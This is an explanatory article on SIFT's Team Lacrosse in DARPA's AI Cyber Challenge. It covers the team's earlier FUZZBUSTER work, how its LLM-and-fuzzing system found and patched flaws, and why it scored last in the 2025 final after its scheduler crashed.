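# David Musliner and Team Lacrosse in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

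## The contest, the team and the 2024 semifinal

Team Lacrosse was a group of researchers at Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), a small research company in Minneapolis. They competed in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. The team was one of seven finalists and came seventh. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists its score as 9.59 points and the winner's as 392.76.

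David Musliner, a computer scientist at SIFT, was one of Team Lacrosse's leading members and spoke for it in public. He had been publishing since 2011 on programs that find and repair flaws in their host computers.

### How the contest worked

Banks, hospitals and utilities all depend on open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, reuse and change. A flaw in one popular component puts everyone who uses it at risk. DARPA wanted to know whether recent AI, especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and code, could find and fix such flaws faster than people do. It organized the contest with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models. The program's official page, DARPA's *AIxCC*, lists $29.5 million in prizes, including $7 million for small businesses.

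The most detailed account of the contest is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey paper whose title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge". Musliner and his SIFT colleague Michael Pelican wrote it with researchers from the universities behind two rival teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the contest's organizers. This collaboration gave the group access to the organizers' own database, but it also means that the account was partly written by competitors.

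Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds flaws in software, proves that they are real and writes repairs. Once a round began, the team could not intervene, even to restart the CRS if it got stuck. The system had to collect its tasks, manage its computers, decide where to look for flaws and submit its answers on its own.

In the final, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, tasks arrived much as work does on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A new release triggered a full scan, in which the CRS had to search the whole codebase, while a merged change triggered a delta scan, in which it concentrated on the change and the code around it. For either task, it could submit proofs of vulnerability, patches, verdicts on other people's warnings, and bundles that tied these together.

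Suppose a clinic's program reads patient records from a file. The first byte of each record gives the length of the patient's name, and the name comes next. The program copies that many letters into a space in memory with room for 16, but its programmer forgot to check that the name fits. A record with the number 5 and the name "Maria" causes no trouble, and the mistake could go unnoticed for years.

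A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. It could start from Maria's record and change it more or less at random by swapping letters, repeating stretches or altering the first byte. A harness, a small program written for the purpose, passes each input straight to the function that reads records, so the fuzzer can test many inputs quickly without running the whole clinic system. Most of the altered records cause no problem, but eventually one contains the number 40 followed by 40 letters. The program copies all 40 letters into the space for 16, and the last 24 overwrite whatever is next to it in memory. An attacker who chooses those 24 letters well may be able to use this error, called a buffer overflow, to change what the program does next.

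The 41-byte record is the proof of vulnerability (PoV), because anyone who runs it through the same harness gets the same failure. The patch adds one line before the copy to reject any record with a length above 16. A patch that rejected every name longer than five letters would also stop the crash, but it would reject most patients' records. To rule out patches like that, the contest asked for ones that keep the program working.

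Now suppose a static analyzer, a tool that examines code without running it, has already flagged the copying line. Such tools raise plenty of false alarms. They commonly write their warnings in a standard format called SARIF, and the contest sent some of these reports to the teams' systems, which had to judge each one valid or invalid. This warning is valid, but it would be invalid if the programmer had checked the length a few lines earlier and the analyzer had missed the check. The CRS could also submit a bundle stating that the 41-byte record, the one-line patch and the warning all concern the same flaw. If the CRS has matched them correctly, a maintainer doesn't have to work out that they belong together.

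A delta scan would point the CRS to roughly the right place if the clinic's careless line went in with yesterday's change, but if the line had been there for a decade, the flaw would come up in a full scan and the CRS would have to search the whole codebase for it.

Fuzzing alone needs some luck to generate the record with 40 letters. An LLM can in principle read the code, identify the missing length check, and write both the record and the patch. It can also sound confident while being wrong about all of this, so a CRS needs a way to test what the model produces.

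### SIFT, FUZZBUSTER and FUZZBOMB

SIFT does contract research in many fields, and security is only one of them. When DARPA introduced the finalists, it called SIFT a research and development small business working in fields including natural language processing, automated planning, cybersecurity, supervisory control and healthcare. In slides for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, SIFT's Dan Thomsen added social science and neuropsychology, and listed clients ranging from NASA to the National Institutes of Health. This kind of work leaves a company with many prototypes and few products, and Lacrosse's system grew out of those prototypes.

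Its earliest predecessor is FUZZBUSTER. Musliner was lead author and Thomsen a co-author of the first paper on it, *FUZZBUSTER: Towards Adaptive Immunity from Cyber Threats* (Musliner, Rye and colleagues, 2011). The researchers had in mind a defense that, like an immune system, runs on the computer it protects and gets better at protecting it.

Musliner, Friedman and colleagues (2013) argued in *Meta-control for Adaptive Cybersecurity in FUZZBUSTER* that defenders needed automation because attackers already had automated tools for finding weaknesses and building exploits for them. FUZZBUSTER looked for faults in the applications on its host machine before an attacker did. When it found one, it refined its description of the underlying vulnerability and repaired the vulnerability in increments. In the clinic example, refinement would mean going from "this particular record crashes the program"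 to "any record with a name over 16 letters crashes the program". A repair that blocks only the first record is nearly useless, because the attacker will send another record with a long name.

The "meta-control" in the title means control over the system's own activity. A program that can search for new faults, study old ones or attempt repairs has to divide its time among these tasks without human supervision. AIxCC competitors faced much the same problem a decade later.

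A second paper from the same year, *Self-Adaptation Metrics for Active Cybersecurity* (Musliner, Friedman and colleagues, 2013), dealt with the drawbacks of repairs. The group, which included Pelican, asked when FUZZBUSTER should change an application, when it should withdraw an earlier change, and when it should give up some of the application's functions for the sake of security. To automate these choices, they needed a numerical measure of an adaptation's quality. A measure that counted only crashes, for example, would rate the clumsy patch for the clinic as perfect. FUZZBUSTER could at least withdraw a bad repair. It worked on a running machine for as long as anyone left it on, whereas a contest system has only hours.

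FUZZBOMB followed in 2016, in a paper by Musliner and five colleagues in the *International Journal on Advances in Security*. Two of the colleagues, Scott Friedman and Michael Boldt, had worked on FUZZBUSTER. The paper's subtitle, "Fully-autonomous detection and repair of cyber vulnerabilities", could also describe AIxCC, which came seven years later.

Zhang and colleagues cite the FUZZBUSTER and FUZZBOMB papers for the fuzzing in Lacrosse's system. They cite a third SIFT project, OpenMIND, for the system's arrangement of cooperating agents. OpenMIND concerned planning in situations that change unexpectedly, and Musliner, Pelican and others published on it in 2021. Lacrosse's links to these earlier projects are well documented, but the citations don't show how much of the old code it kept.

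### The Cyber Grand Challenge

SIFT had also taken part in an earlier DARPA contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. It was AIxCC's predecessor and the first contest between fully autonomous cyber reasoning systems. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, 104 teams registered and 28 got through two rehearsals to the qualifier on June 3, 2015. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), published before the final that August, reported that the 28 systems together found flaws in more than 99 of 131 programs in 24 hours.

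SIFT built a CRS for the contest. Thomsen describes it as a system that manages distributed agents to test and evaluate hypotheses; in other words, it sends suspected bugs to many separate workers to check. SIFT was not among the seven finalists. The finalists included Shellphish, then based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a joint team from the University of Virginia and the company GrammaTech, according to lecture slides from ISSISP (2017), a summer school on information security. Both Shellphish and GrammaTech later took part in AIxCC.

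The older contest was different enough that experience from it was of limited use. Its competitors worked on binaries, programs in the form a processor runs, without the human-written source code. The organizers had made these programs specially, for a small operating system of their own. In the final, each CRS also had to defend its copies of the programs and exploit its opponents' copies.

The Cyber Grand Challenge also set a higher standard of proof. A proof had to either leak information or take control of at least 20 bits of the instruction pointer, the part of the processor that holds the address of the next instruction, and at least 20 bits of another register. In AIxCC, an input that reproducibly made the program crash or otherwise misbehave was enough. The 41-byte patient record would pass in AIxCC, but in the Cyber Grand Challenge somebody would still have had to work out where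 each of the 24 surplus letters ends up.

AIxCC replaced the special-purpose binaries with real open-source projects in C and Java, dropped the attacks on opponents, and supplied LLMs, which competitors in 2016 did not have. SIFT's experience in coordinating many tools without supervision remained useful, but its experience specific to binaries was probably less so. Repairing source code with an LLM was new to everyone.

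### The small-business award

DARPA originally planned a qualifying round and a separate semifinal for AIxCC. In December 2023 it merged them into one event, to be held in August 2024, so that more teams could take part and all of them would have from March through July to build their systems (DARPA, 2023). It also replaced an earlier funding scheme with a small-business track, which offered up to seven companies $1 million each.

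SIFT won one of these awards, under the team name LACROSSE, on March 11, 2024. DARPA (2024) announced that the other six went to Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Zellic, 42-b3yond-6ug, PANACEA and GrammaTech's team, VERSATIL. A panel of government experts had scored written submissions for feasibility, technical soundness, open-source strategy and general quality. The panel was assessing a concept, so the award is evidence that SIFT could explain a plausible one, but it is little help in judging whether the software worked.

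Winning still predicted success reasonably well, as four of the seven winners reached the final: Lacrosse, Shellphish, Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug. The money may have helped, since it arrived at the start of the five months for building. Teams that missed out could still compete through an open track. DARPA was still revising the rules after the teams had started work. Its *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide v3* (2024), the third version of the semifinal rulebook, dates from April.

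### The semifinal of August 2024

The semifinal reached its conclusion at DEF CON 32, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. DARPA ran every team's system on the same five projects:

- the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system
- Nginx, a web server
- SQLite3, a database engine that developers build into other programs
- Jenkins, a server that automates the building and testing of software
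- Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents

The first three are in C and the other two in Java. The organizers had planted artificial flaws in all of them.

According to DARPA (2024), the systems together found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. The agency later gave these results as rates of 37% found and 25% patched, which works out to 59 planted flaws in total. Eleven of the patches were for C code and four were for Java. The systems found at least one flaw in every project and successfully patched at least one in four of the five. They also found a bug in SQLite3 that nobody had planted.

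Andrew Carney, who managed the program for DARPA, called the achievement "nothing short of remarkable", and it was a good result for five months' work on codebases of this size. The 37% figure includes every flaw that at least one system found, so no single CRS could have found a larger share, and most presumably found a much smaller one.

Sources differ on the size of the field. Trail of Bits (2024), the security company behind one of the finalists, gave 39 teams, while Zhang and colleagues counted 42 competing teams. DARPA wrote that it had received "nearly 40" systems, which fits the Trail of Bits figure, so 39 is the better number for the systems that ran. The figure of 42 may include teams that entered but never delivered a system, though Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

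According to DARPA's contest dashboard, a team had to find vulnerabilities of more than one class to be among the seven finalists. A class is a type of mistake from a standard industry list. One example is writing outside a buffer, as in the clinic's program. Another is path traversal, where an attacker uses an altered file name to reach files that should be off limits. The requirement excluded systems that had found only one class of flaw, but it was not a high bar, since two flaws of different classes would satisfy it.

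Lacrosse cleared the threshold, so it had found at least two of the 59 flaws. DARPA's announcement listed the seven finalists alphabetically, without scores or ranks, and the dashboard breaks down their results by class of flaw instead of ranking them. First place is known because the winner, Theori, published it in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024). The announcement doesn't show whether Lacrosse, which came last in 2025, had placed any higher among the finalists in 2024.

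According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), four of the seven finalists were based at universities and three at private companies: Trail of Bits in New York, Theori in Austin and Lacrosse in Minneapolis.

Each finalist won $2 million. With the small-business award, that brought SIFT's prize money to $3 million. SIFT won nothing more in the final, where only the top three teams received prizes. To accept the $2 million and compete in the final, a team had to agree to release its CRS afterwards as open-source software, under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. DARPA wanted other people to be able to use what it had paid for. Its *Open Source Archive* now links to two versions of Lacrosse's system, one from the semifinal and one from the final.

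The finalists had a year to improve their software, and DARPA changed the contest during that time. In the semifinal, a CRS ran inside a tightly restricted environment and could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved. Zhang and colleagues consider the patch rule a mistake because it held back systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. For the final, DARPA let the teams run their systems on rented cloud computers and accepted patches without a PoV from the same team. A system could now score by repairing a flaw it had been unable to trigger, and Lacrosse built its 2025 system to take advantage of this.

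## How the Lacrosse system finds and fixes vulnerabilities

SIFT gave its system for the 2025 final the same name as its team, Lacrosse. Zhang and colleagues, who examined the code and design papers of all seven finalists, describe it most fully. SIFT's *Lacrosse*, the guide released with the code, adds details of the machines the system ran on. Some further details come only from Trail of Bits, a rival that published its "best guess" at each finalist's design shortly before the results came out, without having seen the others' code. It based its guess about Lacrosse on CTF Radiooo's *LACROSSE's AIxCC Final Submission* (2025), a podcast interview with Musliner, Pelican and their colleague Matt McLure.

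If a delta scan contains the clinic program's unchecked copying line, Lacrosse has six hours to find and fix the flaw, compared with twelve in a full scan.

### Handing out the work

The task goes first to a distributor written in Lisp, a programming language with a long history in AI research. The distributor coordinates many agents, separate programs that each do one kind of job, such as writing a patch or fuzzing, which does not require an LLM.

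Trail of Bits gave the distributor's name as "Optimus Zero" and reported 300 to 500 fuzzing agents. SIFT's guide describes a setup with three computers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, one to run the CRS and two for fuzzing. Each has 128 virtual processors, and the total of 384 makes the reported number of agents plausible, at roughly one processor per agent. After launch, the agents take about 15 minutes to start up and connect, and then the system begins its tasks.

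Lacrosse was the only finalist that used Lisp for coordination. The others used Python, some with Rust or Go. SIFT's choice probably reflects the system's age, since Trail of Bits understood Lacrosse to be an updated version of a CRS from almost ten years earlier, around the time of FUZZBOMB.

In the final, several tasks could arrive at once, and a single project could have from one to 55 harnesses. A central distributor can keep track of all of them and give new work to idle agents. But the whole system depends on the distributor, and SIFT's configuration has only one machine for running the CRS. Team Atlanta, the group led by Georgia Tech that won the contest, instead ran several independent CRSs side by side and had them share as little as possible, so that a failure in one would leave the others working.

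### Several models for one question

Lacrosse uses DSPy, an open-source library from Stanford, for jobs that need an LLM. Programmers usually write prompts by hand and adjust the wording until a particular model responds well. With DSPy, they declare the inputs and outputs, and the library builds the prompt. The DSPy documentation includes an example task that analyzes a code repository. Its inputs include the list of files and the text of the README, each with a name and a short description. A declaration for the clinic's program might take the crash report and the faulty function as inputs and give a corrected function as output.

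The same declaration works for different models, though DSPy gives programmers less direct control over the wording each model receives. Lacrosse had access to GPT, Claude and Gemini and, according to Zhang and colleagues, ran them either in parallel or as fallbacks. Running models in parallel costs more but gives some protection against one model's mistakes. A fallback helps when the first model fails to answer, which was a real danger in a contest where nobody could step in. During the unscored practice rounds, Team Atlanta ran into usage quotas, length limits and unexplained outages.

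### Finding the flaw

Lacrosse relied on fuzzing alone to produce PoVs. All the tasks were based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, so they came with build tools and harnesses. SIFT added several things to make the fuzzing more productive.

Fuzzers work better when they start with realistic inputs. Lacrosse had a collection of sample files and apparently used it for every harness. Other teams chose samples for each harness based on its name, its input format or how much of the code the samples reached. Lacrosse's approach is simpler and can't leave out a useful file by mistake, but it might also give the clinic's harness images and spreadsheets that the harness rejects at the first byte.

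An LLM also reads the harness and writes starting inputs in the format that the program expects. Zhang and colleagues write that all the teams had their LLMs do this indirectly, through Python scripts that generate the inputs, but their detailed table lists Lacrosse's LLM as writing the raw input itself. If the table is right, SIFT chose a more direct but more error-prone method. To trigger the clinic's flaw, a record needs the number 40 followed by 40 letters. A script can produce the letters with one multiplication, but an LLM writing them out has to count them, and LLMs often count badly. The fuzzer may still correct a small error by chance.

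Lacrosse used LLM-written inputs only to start fuzzing. Four other finalists also used an LLM to write inputs that would get their fuzzers past an obstacle when they got stuck.

Lacrosse also built its own fuzzing dictionaries without an LLM. These dictionaries list words and byte sequences that have a specific meaning in the program's input. If every patient record had to start with the word PATIENT, random changes would almost never produce that word, but a fuzzer with it in its dictionary could insert it whole.

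For C programs, SIFT added AFL++, a widely used open-source fuzzer. AFL++ records which parts of the program each input reaches and keeps any input that reaches a new part to modify further. Lacrosse ran many fuzzers in parallel and shared these inputs among them. If one fuzzer produced an input that passed the program's first format check, the others could modify that input too. For Java programs, Lacrosse used only the standard fuzzer.

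Eventually one of the fuzzers produces the record with 40 letters. A sanitizer, a checking tool built into the test version of the program, stops the program at the first illegal write and reports the line. Without it, the extra letters might overwrite something unimportant and the error could go unnoticed.

Like all the finalists, Lacrosse submits the record as a PoV as soon as it can. A PoV is worth 2 points at the start of a task and 1 at the deadline, and a duplicate does not count as a wrong submission. To recognize duplicates, Lacrosse compares hashes, which are short values computed from an input's bytes. This is quick but catches only identical inputs. A record with 41 letters has a different hash from one with 40, so Lacrosse treats them as two PoVs even though both trigger the same flaw. The other six teams compared details of the crashes, and two of them also used an LLM to group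 equivalent ones.

Lacrosse had no LLM agent for writing PoVs, while five of its six rivals did. Theori's system could produce a PoV without any fuzzing. To test fuzzing alone, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the 63 flaws the organizers had prepared for the final. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because Java programs often expect inputs in elaborate formats. Some of the flaws it missed required valid PDF files or compressed data, and LLMs that had read the code could help construct these inputs.

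SIFT's choice was therefore reasonable for C and a serious handicap for Java. 42-b3yond-6ug, the other finalist that left PoVs to its fuzzers, earned the second-highest PoV score in the final, so a good fuzzing system could still compete. But it used more advanced methods than Lacrosse, including fuzzers that steer toward chosen parts of the code.

### Suspected flaws and the weighted vote

Lacrosse also used LLMs to look for flaws by reading code. A model could spot the clinic's mistake this way long before a fuzzer triggered it. But LLMs raise many false alarms, so Lacrosse used a weighted vote among several models to assess the suspected flaws.

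Suppose, for illustration, that three models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first and third classify a suspected flaw as real and the second does not, the vote is 0.7 to 0.3 that it is real. Weighted voting can filter out one model's occasional mistake, but it helps less when all the models make the same mistake, which can easily happen because they were trained on much the same public code.

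Zhang and colleagues found that when a suspicion passed, Lacrosse used it only for patches without a PoV. Theori, by contrast, built its whole system around suspected flaws and used them for PoVs, patches and verdicts on SARIF reports. If Lacrosse's LLMs correctly spotted a flaw that its fuzzers never triggered, Lacrosse could earn points only for the patch. It would miss up to 2 points for the PoV and up to 4 more for a bundle linking the PoV and the patch.

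### Writing and checking the patch

In the clinic example, the fuzzers have triggered the flaw, so Lacrosse already has a PoV when it starts on a patch. According to Trail of Bits, an LLM first creates a "vulnerability object", a record containing a description of the crash, its category and a plan for the patch. Zhang and colleagues credit four other finalists, but not Lacrosse, with a separate component for analyzing the root cause, so this step was probably fairly simple.

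The LLM that writes the patch gets the crash report and can search the code for related functions. It also gets the bytes of the PoV, which only two other teams, Team Atlanta and Theori, provided. The bytes are useful here because the model can compare the record's first byte, 40, with the space for 16 letters in the code.

Lacrosse tries cheaper models first and moves to more expensive ones if those fail. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists its most-used models as GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini. The last two are small and inexpensive, which fits this policy. Lacrosse was the only finalist with neither a Claude model nor one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models among its top three.

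Small models were not necessarily a handicap, since Team Atlanta found that GPT-4o mini often did better than larger models on that team's tasks. But each team had $50,000 in LLM credits, and the scoring formula did not reward leaving them unspent. Lacrosse could have afforded to start with a strong model, which might have avoided some failed attempts.

When a patch fails, Lacrosse uses the failure to revise its description of the vulnerability before trying again. All seven systems gave the LLM feedback on failed patches, but Zhang and colleagues single out this revision in their summary of Lacrosse. FUZZBUSTER had also refined its descriptions of vulnerabilities step by step. Suppose the first patch for the clinic rejects records longer than 41 bytes. The PoV is exactly 41 bytes long, so it still crashes the program, and the failure shows that the limit must apply to the name. But a patch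 can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a typing error, and lead the model away from a correct diagnosis.

Lacrosse accepts a patch once it passes three checks:

- The patched program builds.
- The PoV no longer triggers the flaw.
- The project's own tests still pass.

For the second check, Lacrosse uses only one PoV, even if it has found several for the same flaw. Suppose the clinic's program also accepts an older record format, and a second line copies names from those records into the same space. A patch that adds the length check only to the first line would pass Lacrosse's test, but an overlong name in the older format would still overflow the space.

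The organizers would probably catch this. They tested each patch against their own PoVs and those from all the teams, and a patch had to stop every PoV for the flaw it was meant to fix. Trail of Bits built its system to submit PoVs that might break other teams' patches.

Using one PoV saves time while the LLM is still trying out patches. Team Atlanta did the same at that stage but ran all its PoVs before submitting. That final check would probably have taken Lacrosse little time, because rebuilding a large project usually takes much longer than running a few more inputs. Zhang and colleagues measured build times of up to eight minutes.

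A patch can pass all the automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two LLM patching agents the flaws from the final, along with working PoVs, and manually reviewed the patches that passed. They rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed the program's behavior in ways its tests didn't cover. Two finalists briefly fuzzed the patched program to look for remaining problems, and three had an LLM review at least some patches, but Lacrosse did neither.

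Lacrosse also had no method for choosing the smallest set of patches that would cover all its PoVs. Four other finalists did this because the organizers counted redundant patches as wrong. Lacrosse was particularly at risk of submitting redundant patches because it could mistake two records of the same flaw for separate problems.

### Patches without a PoV

If the fuzzers had never produced the 40-letter record, Lacrosse could still have submitted a patch for a suspected vulnerability that its LLMs had flagged. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lacrosse wrote such patches from the changed code in a delta scan, which suggests that it wrote few or none for full scans. Lacrosse held these patches until 30 minutes before the deadline.

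The wait gave the fuzzers time to find a PoV, so that Lacrosse could test its patch or drop it if a better one had turned up. But waiting also lowered the patch's value, which fell steadily from 6 points at the start of a task to 3 at the deadline. With half an hour left in a six-hour delta scan, a correct patch earned 3.25 points. The two other finalists that submitted patches without a PoV waited less. Theori held its patches for at least 45 minutes, when a patch was worth up to 5.63 points. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, a team based at Texas A&M University, waited until halfway through the task, when a patch was worth 4.5.

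The reason for caution was that the organizers multiplied each task's score by an accuracy multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions among those that counted as either correct or wrong. If Lacrosse has a correct PoV, patch and bundle for a task and adds one wrong patch, r is 3/4 and the multiplier is 0.996, which lowers the task's score by less than half a percent. Six wrong patches would lower it by about 20%. If Lacrosse has no points for the task, a wrong guess doesn't lower its score.

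An occasional guess therefore risked little, and SIFT's long delay looks more cautious than the rules required. Theori allowed its system up to two patches without a PoV for every one with a PoV, according to Trail of Bits. Team Atlanta could have submitted patches without PoVs but chose not to after internal testing. It later acknowledged that Theori's system had produced three correct ones, and said it wanted to explore the method further.

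Trail of Bits also wrote that Lacrosse used "LLM consensus and a confidence algorithm" to decide which patches to submit. This may refer to the weighted vote on suspected flaws, since Zhang and colleagues found no LLM review of the patches.

### Verdicts on warnings, and bundles

If a SARIF report flags the clinic's copying line, Lacrosse gives an LLM the full report and the surrounding code, then submits the model's verdict. Unlike the other six systems, it does not first check that the report is in the right format or that the file and line exist. It also does not consult its own PoVs.

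An LLM can reach a verdict on any report, including a false alarm. Systems that waited for a matching PoV had no good way to call a report invalid, because the lack of a PoV doesn't prove the code is safe. Five of the 13 reports in the final were invalid. Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, which also relied mainly on an LLM's judgment, got 9 and 10 of the 13 right, but their LLMs could fetch more code when needed. If the clinic's program checks the name's length in another file, Lacrosse's model may never see the check and could wrongly call the warning valid.

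The table compares four of these choices across the finalists, using the data of Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | LLM agent writes PoVs | PoVs tested before submitting a patch | Patches without a PoV | Main basis for SARIF verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Yes | All | None | Matching PoV |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None | Matching PoV |
| Theori | Yes | All | After at least 45 minutes | List of suspected flaws |
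| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Yes | Up to 5 | Halfway through the task | Matching PoV, otherwise LLM |
| Shellphish | Yes | Up to 20 per flaw | None | LLM |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | No | All | None | LLM, otherwise matching PoV |
| Lacrosse | No | 1 | 30 minutes before the deadline | LLM |

Lacrosse's last step is to bundle each patch with the PoV that prompted it, so it doesn't have to work out which ones belong together. A correct bundle earns half the combined score of the PoV and the patch, up to 4 points. Adding a matching SARIF report could earn another 3 points, but a wrong match would make the whole bundle's score negative. Lacrosse avoided that risk because it never included a SARIF report.

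A bundle could also fail because its patch didn't work. Zhang and colleagues found that this was the cause in seven of the eight incorrect bundles the finalists submitted. A patch that passed Lacrosse's single-PoV test but failed the organizers' wider test would lose its own points and make its bundle's score negative.

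## The 2025 final: what Lacrosse scored and why it came last

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) scheduled three practice rounds for the finalists, in April, May and early June, and the scored round for June 26. Each CRS had to be running on its rented computers by then.

The scored round lasted about 143 hours, or six days, and had seven phases. In each phase the organizers released a batch of tasks. There were 53 tasks, but five had no harness and didn't count. The other 48 were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. The smallest project, libexif, which reads the data that cameras store in photographs, has 16,000 lines of code. The largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, has 4.9 million. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on LLMs. A team that exceeded either budget would get no points for anything it submitted afterwards.

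### The scores

The scores below come from Carney's slides, and the spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues. The four category scores are the points before the accuracy multiplier is applied.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Correct submissions | Final score | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | 91.27% | 392.76 | $103,300 |
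| Trail of Bits | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | 89.33% | 219.35 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | 44.44% | 210.68 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | 53.77% | 153.70 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | 94.83% | 135.89 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | 89.23% | 105.03 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 42.86% | 9.59 | $7,800 |

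Lacrosse scored 2.4% of the winner's total and less than a tenth of the sixth-place team's. All its points came from proving, patching and bundling a single flaw in a C program.

### From 10.73 points to 9.59

Lacrosse's category scores add up to 10.73. They also contain some information about when it made its submissions, because PoVs and patches lose value over time. DARPA multiplied the full value of each by

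0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time)

which falls from 1 at the start of a task to 0.5 at the deadline. Lacrosse's 5.43 out of a possible 6 points for the patch corresponds to a multiplier of 0.905, with 81% of the time left. Its 1.68 out of 2 for the PoV corresponds to 0.84, with 68% of the time left. Lacrosse therefore submitted the patch about 19% of the way through the task and the PoV about 32% of the way through.

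The rule for duplicates probably explains this order, which looks backwards for a system that usually starts from a PoV. When a team submitted several PoVs for the same flaw, only the last one scored, so each new duplicate replaced an earlier and more valuable one.

The bundle score supports this. Half the combined value of the patch and the PoV that scored would be about 3.56 points, but Lacrosse received 3.62 for the bundle. The difference fits a bundle containing an earlier PoV worth 1.81 points, the value of a PoV submitted 19% of the way through the task, when the patch arrived. So Lacrosse seems to have submitted a PoV and a patch at about the same time, then kept sending PoVs for the same flaw. If the task was a delta scan, the patch came after 68 minutes and the last PoV after 115. If it was a full scan, both times would be twice as long.

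The duplicates cost Lacrosse only about a tenth of a point directly. Wrong submissions cost more. Carney's figure of 42.86% correct equals 3/7, and with r = 3/7 the accuracy multiplier is

1 − (1 − 3/7)⁴ = 1 − (4/7)⁴ ≈ 0.893

Multiplying 10.73 by 0.893 gives the final 9.59.

Zhang and colleagues' table lists only five of Lacrosse's seven submissions: one correct PoV, one correct bundle and three patches, of which one was correct. The table leaves out duplicates, so the two missing submissions were probably duplicates that DARPA counted as wrong. It also gives Lacrosse's accuracy penalty as 10.7%, which matches three correct submissions out of seven. Three out of five would give a multiplier of 0.974 and a score of about 10.46.

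The two submissions that counted against Lacrosse's accuracy can't have been PoVs, because duplicate PoVs didn't affect it. Duplicate bundles and redundant patches did, so the most likely explanation is that Lacrosse submitted two extra patches or bundles for a flaw it had already fixed.

All seven submissions probably concerned the same task. A wrong patch for another task would not have reduced these points. Theori's share of correct submissions was almost as low as Lacrosse's, but it lost only 7.2% of its points because many of its wrong submissions were concentrated in a few tasks. That loss still dropped it from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. Lacrosse would have been last even without the penalty.

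### The crash

According to SIFT's postmortem, as Zhang and colleagues summarize it, Lacrosse stopped working because the computer that ran its central scheduler ran out of memory and crashed, and the system could not recover. The scheduler is presumably the Lisp distributor, and nobody at SIFT could log in to restart it.

Zhang and colleagues add that the system's only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for one planted flaw. This can't be literally true, since Lacrosse also scored with a patch and a bundle, but it explains the late PoV. Lacrosse treated every distinct input as a new discovery, and hundreds of fuzzers can quickly produce small variations.

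The flood may have caused the crash. If the distributor kept a record of every supposed new flaw and started a patching job for each, 1,200 of them could have used up its memory. Alternatively, the distributor may have failed first for some other reason, and the fuzzers, receiving no new work, kept testing the same program and submitting what they found. Zhang and colleagues' summary and the scores are compatible with both explanations. Better recognition of duplicates might have saved the system in the first case, while in the second Lacrosse needed a way to restart its distributor.

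The crash probably happened in the second phase, which contained 43 of the 63 planted flaws, including 25 in C. Lacrosse scored only in C, and all the planted flaws in the first phase were in Java, but Zhang and colleagues found that Lacrosse contributed only in the early phases.

Its SARIF score supports this. The organizers sent seven of the 13 warnings in the second phase, and Lacrosse needed little more than a call to an LLM to judge each one, but it submitted no verdicts. A working distributor is unlikely to have ignored all seven, so the distributor had probably failed, or at least stalled, before most of them arrived.

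These clues fit more than one flaw. The 25 flaws in the second phase were spread over nine C projects, and the flaw could also have come from the third phase. DARPA has released the software that turned the contest's event logs into scores. That software and the logs together should show exactly which flaw it was.

Other teams had serious failures too. Trail of Bits and Theori both did well early on, but Trail of Bits stopped gaining ground after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a Wireshark task in the third phase filled both teams' disks, because its compiled files needed about a terabyte. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Shellphish set its LLM budget incorrectly. Even the winner failed silently on every task based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, while its system continued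 to report that it was running.

Team Atlanta withstood that failure because the rest of its system kept scoring in all seven phases, while Lacrosse lost everything when one computer failed. The practice rounds, which used a separate set of tasks under similar conditions, were supposed to expose such weaknesses. But they could easily have missed a failure triggered only by a flood of PoVs or an unusually large batch of tasks.

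The spending figures fit an early crash, although they don't prove one. Lacrosse spent about $7,100 on computing, 8% of its computing budget, and about $600 on LLMs, just over 1% of its LLM budget. SIFT's setup used few computers, so its bill might have been fairly low even without a crash. Lacrosse spent the least of any finalist but the most per point, at about $810, compared with about $150 for Theori and about $260 for Team Atlanta.

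### Was fuzzing to blame?

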